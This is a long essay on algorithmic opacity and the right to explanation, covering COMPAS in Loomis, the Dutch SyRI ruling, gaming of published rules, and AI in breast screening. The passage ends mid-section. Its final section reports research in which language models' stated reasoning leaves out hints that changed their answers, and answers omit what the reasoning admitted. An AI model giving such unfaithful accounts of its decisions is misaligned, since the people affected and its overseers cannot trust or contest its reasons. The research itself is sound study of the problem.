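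The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
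- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the program disproportionately labels minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful with a score of eight out of ten, but not how much to discount it. Knowing only that the score may be too high or too low, the judge could reasonably ignore it, or just as easily rely on it anyway.

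The secrecy left the court unable to settle a dispute about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that the program counted being male as a risk factor. The State believed that it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court still held that the program's use of gender "promotes accuracy". That may be true of risk prediction in general, but it was a bold finding about a calculation the court had not seen. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

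Loomis lost mainly because the sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given them little or no weight. At sentencing, however, he had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and a judge defending his own sentence may not be a reliable witness to what influenced it. The ruling is therefore weak authority for using secret scores that do affect a sentence. The Houston school district, by contrast, had made low scores an official ground for ending teachers' contracts.

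### The Hague: a risk model that the State would not show the judges

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. It linked records from several public bodies and flagged people for possible investigation. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) could hardly think of any personal data they did not cover. A report flagging someone could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing. By the time of the case, the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas.

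The government did not disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in each project. Its opponents, mainly civil rights organisations, described SyRI as a dragnet that used self-learning software. The State replied that the system only compared existing files using a simple decision tree. It said that each indicator carried points, that less common indicators carried more, and that people who scored below a cut-off were not flagged. The court could not confirm this account because the State had given it no "objectively verifiable information". The State said it withheld the information because citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators.

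On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion, but the law had to balance that aim fairly against privacy. The court could not tell whether the risk model singled out people because they were poor or had an immigrant background. The law also did not require an independent body to review in advance whether a project needed all the data it would link. An advisory group gave non-binding advice, and its members came from bodies with an interest in finding fraud.

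The court objected to keeping the model secret without other safeguards to compensate, but it did not hold that a government must publish its fraud indicators. This suggests that a similar law could survive if an independent body inspected the model. The court also refused to order the State to disclose the models, so SyRI ended with its workings still secret. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, the government announced that April that it did not plan to appeal.

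### Checking a decision without understanding it

Understanding a decision is different from being able to check it, and a law may provide only one. A Houston teacher could understand the claim that her pupils had improved less than average but had no way to check it. A dismissed air traffic controller who knows no chemistry can check a urine test by sending a second sample to another laboratory. The CJEU's ruling on CK's phone contract mostly helps people understand a score, while the list the Vienna expert proposed would have let CK check hers.

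There are also several things to check, and a person may be able to check one but not another.

| What to check | Houston teacher | Loomis | Person flagged by SyRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Were the data right? | Partly: she saw which pupils counted as hers, but not all the test scores | Largely: he saw 21 answers about his record | No: nobody had to tell her that she had been flagged |
| Was the calculation right? | No | No | No |
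| Does the score predict or measure what it should? | Experts could debate the method in general | Other states had studied it, with mixed results | No: even the court did not see how the State had validated the model |

The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check his data. Checking it would have helped him if, for example, one of the 12 arrests belonged to another man. But he couldn't have told the judge whether removing that arrest would lower his risk score from nine to four or leave it at nine. To know whether a mistake changed the score, a person needs either the weights or a new calculation with the correct figure.

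The third kind of check doesn't require the formula. Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, analysed the COMPAS scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. As the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted, they found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed. Such a study can expose a fault that no individual would notice in her own case, though it can't show whether Northpointe's software calculated Loomis's score correctly.

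Seeing the formula may not be enough either. The Houston teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores, which depended on the results of pupils throughout the state. It would be more practical for an independent examiner to rerun SAS's own software with the corrected data, a check like the one a data protection authority could make for CK. SAS would not have to publish its code, but the examiner would also need permission to test it, because rerunning faulty software would repeat its errors.

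### Whose interests secrecy serves

A company that has spent years developing a scoring method has a fair reason to keep it from competitors, but most of what a teacher needs to check her score would be of little use to them. EU law allows a judge to see a trade secret and decide how much the affected person may learn. The Houston approach puts more pressure on the seller, because a public body that cannot defend a secret score has to stop using it and may look for a supplier willing to have its system inspected.

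In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) are wary of leaving this choice to the public body. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but can pursue their own interests unobserved. Public bodies, and to some extent private ones, act for the public, but may cite trade secrets or the risk of gaming to hide a cheap or biased system. Their interests can diverge from those of the people they assess, as when Houston's school district saved money by refusing to recalculate scores while the teacher bore the risk of error.

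Their remedy starts with disclosing how often a system is wrong, in which direction and for which groups, because this information does not help competitors or cheats. If error rates differed greatly between groups, or one kind of mistake was much more common than the other, the decision-maker would have to disclose more unless it could justify not doing so. ProPublica's figures would probably have triggered this requirement for COMPAS. The proposal works less well for SyRI, where some errors stay hidden, as they did with Uber's dismissals. To count the cheats SyRI had missed, the State would have had to investigate a random sample of people the system had not flagged.

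### When people can game a known rule

The Dutch government's fear that people would game a published rule is reasonable for some kinds of evidence. Suppose a welfare office suspects that people with very low water use are claiming for a home where they do not live. Of 1,000 claimants, 50 are cheating. The rule flags 40 of them and 95 honest people, so about 30% of the flags are correct. If the office publishes the rule, half of the 40 cheats might leave a tap running, which costs almost nothing and does not make their claims honest. The office would then flag 20 cheats and the same 95 honest people, and only about 17% of the flags would be correct.

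The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is much weaker where faking a feature is hard or impossible. Loomis could not undo 12 arrests by learning how many points each was worth. He could have lied about drug use or his friends in his COMPAS interview, but he didn't need the formula to guess that admitting to drug use wouldn't help him. A teacher who wants better scores can drill her pupils for the test knowing only that it counts. SyRI's secrecy was also incomplete. The government had told parliament that someone with several lock-up garages who registered many vehicles in a short time might attract suspicion, so a fraudster who learned of this could have registered the vehicles in someone else's name.

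People may also respond to a rule by doing what it is meant to encourage. Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and wins a result the person does not deserve. A borrower who pays her bills on time because she has learned that late payments count against her has become a better credit risk. Keeping the rule secret would prevent this kind of improvement as well as gaming.

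People try to satisfy a rule even when it is hidden from them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes this, and gives the example of students who retake admission tests or choose easier classes to raise their grades. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that these efforts can make a secret rule less accurate than a published one. They compare the errors of two systems designed to withstand gaming, one published and one hidden, and call the difference the "price of opacity".

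For example, a college wants students whose real level is at least 60, and knows that coaching can add up to 10 points to a test score without improving the student's level. It therefore sets the pass mark at 70. If it announces the mark, an applicant at level 62 gets enough coaching to reach 70, while one at 58 can reach only 68, so the college admits exactly the students it wants. If it hides the mark, the applicant at 62 may guess that 65 is enough, get only enough coaching to reach that, and fail.

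Ghalme and colleagues identify conditions under which the price of opacity is above zero and transparency is the better policy. They don't show that transparency is always better. In the example, the college has to know how much coaching can achieve, and suitable applicants still waste time on coaching. A designer can also learn from experience. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that publishes its rule, sees how people respond and revises it until neither side has reason to change. But revising a rule takes time, and a welfare office whose water-use rule stops working may have nothing to replace it with.

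So the gaming argument justifies keeping some things from the public, such as an indicator that people can easily fake and officials cannot easily verify, but not the sources of the data or the error rates. It also doesn't justify keeping the model from judges, such as those on the Hague court, who were not applying for benefits and had no reason to game the system.

### Explanations owed to citizens

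Vredenburgh's argument began with a person who must live under an institution's decisions, whereas Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, begins with the community in whose name the institution acts. He describes power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return. Good results are not enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also use it within proper rules (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to hold it (authority). In a democracy, that right comes from the citizens' authorisation.

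Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that citizens must be able to tell whether officials are meeting both conditions. He imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter wardens at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up rubbish, she cannot tell whether he is a warden. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give its wardens authority, because part of having authority is that people can recognise it. Citizens likewise cannot hold officials to rules if they cannot find out whether the officials follow them. Since citizens cannot judge a computerised decision system without knowing how it works, officials who use one must be able to explain it.

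They don't have to explain every decision to everyone. They need only be able to give an explanation if asked, often of the system as a whole, that would let a "reasonably competent" citizen judge it. The explanation should cover such things as which rule the system applies, whether the evidence is proper, whether small changes in the data would reverse the result, and who made the choices. Lazar cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case where an explanation exposed a rule that the government should not have applied. Wisconsin's use of COMPAS raises the question of who made the choices. Somebody at Northpointe decided how much a defendant's youth should count relative to his record, and no voter or legislator authorised that person to do so.

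This argument is related to public reason, the idea that a state may use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. The political philosopher John Rawls made the idea influential, and Reuben Binns applied it to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. Lazar classes Binns's argument with Vredenburgh's because both rest on the rights of the people affected. Lazar cares less about whether everyone could accept the reasons than about whether they are on the public record, where people can object to them. He also argues that a justification alone would not satisfy the publicity requirement, because it may show that a decision was right without showing how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it.

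The two starting points lead to different conclusions about Loomis. If the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway, the secret score did Loomis little harm, and his personal claim to an explanation is fairly weak. The people of Wisconsin would still have a complaint, because their courts were using a method that the state's highest court did not understand.

Lazar's approach also suits the SyRI case better. Two individuals joined the claim, but The Hague District Court refused to hear them because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. That would have been hard to show, since the law did not require anyone to tell them. The organisations could sue because they represented the general interest. But the teacher with one wrong test result needs a right of her own, because a public report on EVAAS would almost certainly miss that error.

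### Whether anyone would read them

An account of a fraud model can benefit citizens even if hardly any of them would read it, because other people read on their behalf. The Houston union hired an expert, ProPublica analysed court data, and Dutch civil rights groups studied the SyRI legislation. Similarly, most voters never read a government's accounts, but they benefit because auditors and opposition politicians do. Lazar's duty also requires only that citizens be able to obtain an explanation, whether or not most of them read it.

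Lazar answers the gaming objection similarly. If publishing an explanation would help people cheat, officials can give it in confidence to the citizens' representatives, as the armed forces may do with military secrets. This is sensible, but it weakens his own standard. A citizen who cannot see the explanation cannot judge the system herself and has to trust her representative's judgment. The arrangement satisfies the publicity requirement only if she can at least judge the representative.

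The Dutch advisory group would fail that test, since its members came from bodies that wanted to find fraud. A better inspector would have no stake in the system, could run the model on cases it chose, and would publish its conclusions even when it had to keep the indicators secret. It would also need the power to stop the system, or a duty to report to someone who has that power, because otherwise a minister could hear its objections in private and ignore them.

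## AI in breast screening: whether proven accuracy can replace explanation

The Dutch State never showed the Hague court how it had validated SyRI's risk model. Software that reads mammograms can be just as opaque, but researchers have tested one such program on tens of thousands of women and counted the cancers. If testing has shown that a program is accurate, a hospital might reasonably ask why anyone should also have to explain its results.

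### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each scan for cancer risk, and in most cases only one radiologist then read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings, and 262 in the control group. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

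Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed anyone, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 cancers against 93. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% rise, and it narrowly met that standard.

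The trial's best-known result is about sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening detects. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), a significant difference. However, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only about 11 fewer afterwards. Many of the remaining extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. The trial is good evidence that these radiologists did at least as well with the program as without it, while doing much less work, but it does not show that AI saves lives.

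### What the radiologist sees

Transpara gives each scan a score from 1 to 10. In the trial, one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious spots and gave each a number from 1 to 98. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start but were told to read the scan before switching on the marks.

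A mark shows the radiologist where to look, but not why a spot scored 84 rather than 40. The reason might be the spot's shape, its density or a quirk of the scanner. The overall score adds little. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* reports that a later version of the program takes the highest spot score and converts it using a proprietary table. In the trial, the radiologist saw no marks on scans that scored 1 to 7. If a spot on such a scan worried her, she could not find out whether the program had given it a low score or had not detected it.

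The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, an effect they call "beneficial bias". Knowing that a scan is low-risk should help a radiologist raise fewer false alarms, and knowing that it is high-risk should help them miss fewer cancers. The radiologists still used their own judgment. The program flagged about 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

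### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations from systems like this, and called a general preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this theory. London concludes that where doctors understand causes poorly, they should trust a well-tested result more than a good theory.

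He would restrict even an accurate black box to the task on which researchers have tested it, compare it with normal care in prospective trials, and keep checking it afterwards. Transpara has passed a trial of this kind. A hospital would need a very good reason to replace it with a program whose every step doctors could follow but which found 20 fewer cancers.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because software changes and a drug like aspirin doesn't. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. This is probably an improvement, but the trial didn't test the newer version. A radiologist also has to decide whether each mark the software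 makes is mistaken, while a doctor who prescribes aspirin has no such output to check.

A well-known case from pneumonia care shows that accuracy can hide a dangerous pattern. An opaque model trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The records showed this pattern because doctors had sent the asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. London replies that the model's predictions were sound for the question its data could answer, and that the mistake would lie in using them for a different one. That is correct, but researchers spotted the problem because they had also trained a model with readable rules on the same records. In a test on those records, the pattern would have raised the opaque model's accuracy score. A trial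 might also have exposed the problem, but by harming patients.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the benefits of AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so London's phrase "lethal prejudice" may also describe the opposite preference, for accurate black boxes.

### What an average leaves out

High average accuracy does little for a woman whose scan the program has misjudged. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined the scores of 1,254 women with breast cancer and found that 26 had received the lowest possible score. Radiologists had detected the cancers in three of these women at screening. Under the Swedish procedure, such a scan would go to one reader, who would already know that the program had rated it low-risk. An individual woman could therefore be worse off than with two readers, even though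 women as a group do better.

An explanation probably would not save a woman whose cancer the program missed. The program marked nothing on her scan, so an explanation would have to cover everything it passed over. She would probably gain more from a radiologist who read the scan before seeing the program's score. Averages can also hide differences between groups, which have to be found by counting results for each group. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so its results cannot establish whether the program works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Fewer invasive lobular cancers were also detected in the AI group (31 against 40). This may be chance, but an auditor could investigate it without knowing how the program works.

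Accuracy figures also don't determine how sensitive the program should be. Imagine 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. At one setting, a program flags 200 scans, including 45 of the cancers. At a more sensitive setting, it flags 400 and catches 51. The second setting finds six more cancers and causes 194 more false alarms, about 32 for each extra cancer. The first makes fewer mistakes in total, 170 against 358, but comparing totals treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Screening programmes already balance these errors differently. The Swedish trial recalled about 2% of women, while a Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues recalled more than 6%.

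Someone has to choose the setting by weighing a late diagnosis against weeks of fear and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. A technical explanation of the software would not show whether they weighed these well. Whoever made the choice owes women a justification, and London's argument gives no reason to withhold it.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, raises a different objection, that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. He cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time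 with a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's answer differed.

This is a strong argument against approving software on laboratory figures alone. It has little force against the Swedish trial, which measured what radiologists and software achieved together, and Buijsman accepts that this part of his argument doesn't apply to an opaque system that still produces better results. The trial can't show how carefully radiologists will read mammograms after ten years with the program. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection may have risen during the trial because radiologists came to trust the AI more, but that trust could later make them careless.

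### Whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes

Radiologists sometimes follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

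If explanations exposed such mistakes, that would be a strong reason to require them. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians, most of them doctors, written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, together with chest X-rays. Some AI predictions came from a normal model and others from one deliberately biased, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

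| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis and should have revealed that the model was biased.

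*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining AI advice to 220 doctors reading chest X-rays. One drew a box around the suspicious area, and the other compared the X-ray with typical images from other patients. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the box were correct 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw the comparison. When the advice was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The box made doctors more likely to accept good advice without helping them detect bad advice.

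Doctors' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed drug doses. The AI's suggestions changed what they prescribed, but adding a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the suggestion, had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found these explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations affected their prescriptions.

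All four experiments used test cases, and doctors may take more care with a real patient. But the results make sense, because a box or heat map shows where the software found something and the doctor still has to judge what is there. Buijsman reports that explanations reduced over-reliance in a few studies, mostly outside medicine, where researchers had designed them to make the answer easier to check. A mark on a mammogram makes checking easier when the radiologist has overlooked a spot, because she can now examine it. It helps much less when she has already seen the spot and cannot decide whether it is cancer. Showing her the same area on the woman's previous scan might help more, even though it would explain nothing about the software.

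*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. The slightly better results for the normal model with heat maps are consistent with this. But this evidence also suggests that a law requiring heat maps would do little to protect patients from software errors.

### Asking more of machines than of people

Suppose a radiologist recalls a woman for tests because her left breast "looks wrong", but cannot explain further. The radiologist may well be right. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans et al., 2016) found that radiologists did better than chance after seeing a mammogram for half a second, though they could not reliably locate the cancer. Most hospitals would accept the radiologist's hunch and do the tests. It is not obvious that they should demand more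 explanation from a program that gives the same scan a score of 10.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that AI should not be held to a higher standard of explanation than people. Much human judgment rests on processes the person cannot observe, and people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. *The Psychologist* reports research suggesting that we also overrate how well we understand experts' decisions. We accept a short reason from a person that refers to beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the equivalent from software, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They think other checks should be stricter when more is at stake, whether a person or software makes the decision. Medical screening is one of their examples of work that needs both prior certification and regular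 checks on results. They criticise a UK House of Lords committee for proposing in 2018 that regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine, even if this made it less accurate.

They allow one exception, which is that holding AI to a stricter standard would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less biased than people.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, the philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard on two grounds. First, people design software and can change it, so they are more responsible for its decisions than for another person's. After a Boeing 737 MAX crash that killed 189 people, for example, investigators needed to know that the plane's control system relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would not have told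 them this. Second, some networks work with combinations of pixels that match no human concept. Any ordinary reason we attribute to such a network is an approximation, and we cannot tell whether it is faithful.

Zerilli and colleagues would compare the record of the radiologist with the hunch to that of the program, and require no explanation from either. The program's record is easier to measure. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year sees only about 30 women with cancer, too few to measure her misses well, whereas a hospital can run the software on thousands of old scans whose outcomes it knows. But her colleagues can question her. In the trial, radiologists referred nearly 4% of scans to a meeting where two of them reassessed the case. There she might notice that the tissue had changed since the last scan, or change her mind. The program will give the same scan a 10 again, but engineers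 can test it in a way that nobody can test a hunch, by blanking out part of the image and seeing whether the score falls.

A radiologist's blind spot affects only the scans she reads, and a second reader may not share it, but a blind spot in the software affects every hospital that uses that version. In the Swedish procedure, it can also mean that no second reader sees the scan. Zerilli and colleagues reply to such arguments that a wider impact means higher stakes, which would call for more scrutiny of a person too. In practice, the software still gets more scrutiny than any one radiologist.

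So it is reasonable to ask more of the program's manufacturer than of the radiologist, but we should ask for information about design and testing. The Boeing example supports this, since an engineer with access to the design could have found the reliance on one sensor before the crash. It does not support demanding a better reason for each scan, and Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument about pixels counts against that demand, because a reason produced for the radiologist's benefit may be unfaithful. For an individual recall, the program should have to point to the area if possible and have a known record of being right, which is roughly the standard we set for the radiologist.

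### What a hospital must be told

Article 13 of the AI Act makes a similar division. The manufacturer must enable the hospital, as deployer, to use the output appropriately, with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", as quoted in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. The instructions must cover the system's purpose and accuracy, planned changes, maintenance and software updates, and the measures that allow people to oversee it. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies the points that concern explaining outputs. Two of these, on features that help explain an output and on information for interpreting it, apply only "where applicable". So a manufacturer that cannot explain why its network gave a spot a score of 84 can probably still comply, as long as the hospital has what it needs to use the score sensibly.

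A good instruction for this purpose can be short. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a guide from Transpara's manufacturer for users of a version with three risk categories. The guide lists the expected number of cancers per 1,000 scans as 0.25 in the low category, 4 in the intermediate and 167 in the elevated. A radiologist who reads it knows that about five in six "elevated" scans show no cancer. The warnings attached to COMPAS scores did not include such numbers for judges.

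Accuracy figures may not hold in every hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on about 116,000 past scans from the UK's National Health Service. When researchers then ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new scans differed so much from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. A hospital therefore needs to compare the manufacturer's figures with its own results, and again after each update.

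Article 13 does not require the manufacturer to tell the hospital why it chose a particular threshold. The reasons for key design choices belong in the technical documentation, which regulators can see. This leaves a gap, because the hospital has to answer to the women it recalls or sends home. Mammography software normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, so these duties apply to it only from the later starting date of August 2028.

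The Act gives the woman being screened even less. Breast screening is not an Annex III use, so she has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If the hospital recalls her, further images or a biopsy will usually show whether she has cancer, which matters more to her than how the software scored her scan. If the hospital wrongly sends her home, she may find a lump a year later and want to know whether the software gave her scan a low score or a radiologist dismissed a mark. She can find out only if the hospital kept the score and the marks. Article 13 helps her indirectly by requiring the instructions to describe, where relevant, how the hospital can collect, store and interpret the software's logs.

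## Language models that give their own reasons

Unlike a mammography program that marks a spot without giving a reason, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce a well-written reason for almost any decision. Suppose a recruiter at a city council gives a model a job description and a candidate's application, and asks whether to interview her and why. The model recommends rejecting her because she has supervised staff for only two years. The recruiter could paste this reason into a letter. It would be short, relevant and easy to contest, and so more useful than the reply CK received about "equal weighting", but it may not be why the model recommended rejecting her.

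### How a model produces a reason

A language model generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The system produces both the recommendation and the reason this way. No separate part of it inspects the calculation that led to "reject" and reports on it. If the reason comes after the recommendation, the model writes a reason that fits both the application and a rejection, and many different reasons would usually fit.

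Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 invented cases from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each prompt stated the decision and asked only for an explanation. The models had not made these decisions, so their explanations could not describe how they had decided. Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts, and got an explanation in nearly every case.

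Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning has a better claim to be a cause of the answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model takes it as input when it generates the answer. A model that works through a long calculation may need those steps to get it right. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chain of thought can be necessary and still omit information the model used. When a model assesses a candidate, the whole application remains in the input, and any part of it can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also found that the steps that look important to readers differ from those that affect the answer.

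### Counting the hints that go unmentioned

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce one. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question and the model picks C. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and the model picks A. The hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

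Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt can change models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

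Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

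These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because his hints were more explicit or his definition of a mention was broader. A second method of classifying the same texts raised his overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

Anthropic later reported that its newer models hardly used such hints, which would make the test uninformative. Redwood Research checked this on thirty models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, in a post titled *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*. All thirty sometimes switched to wrong answers that the hints suggested, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that switched most often, and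 their reasoning rarely mentioned the hint. But for the newest models, Redwood could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.

Every model in the Redwood test was also more likely to mention a wrong hint than a right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood removed questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without help. If this holds outside exams, an auditor who studies only a model's mistakes will overestimate how openly it reasons.

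The candidate would normally see only the final answer, which is even less complete. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
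| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of the 819 such answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, although the model's reasoning mentioned it 93% of the time. Searching for words such as "source" or "evaluation" is crude and will count some accidental matches, but it is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A council that keeps only the letters it sends would lose most of the evidence of what influenced those letters.

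*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects that leaving out a hint does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. Some omissions are due to limits on length, and models given more room mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write a weak argument for A, which may then lead it to answer A. The argument would be a real cause of the answer, though not the first one.

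That is a good reason not to assume that every incomplete chain of thought has no effect on the answer, but it would not help a rejected candidate much. If her religion led the model to write a harsh paragraph about her experience, and that paragraph led to the rejection, she would still need to know that her religion played a part. Sometimes the reasoning barely affects the answer. In one small model tested in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a cue suggesting an answer raised agreement with it from 37% to 95%, and most of the reasoning that followed had no appreciable effect on the answer.

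### From exam questions to applicants

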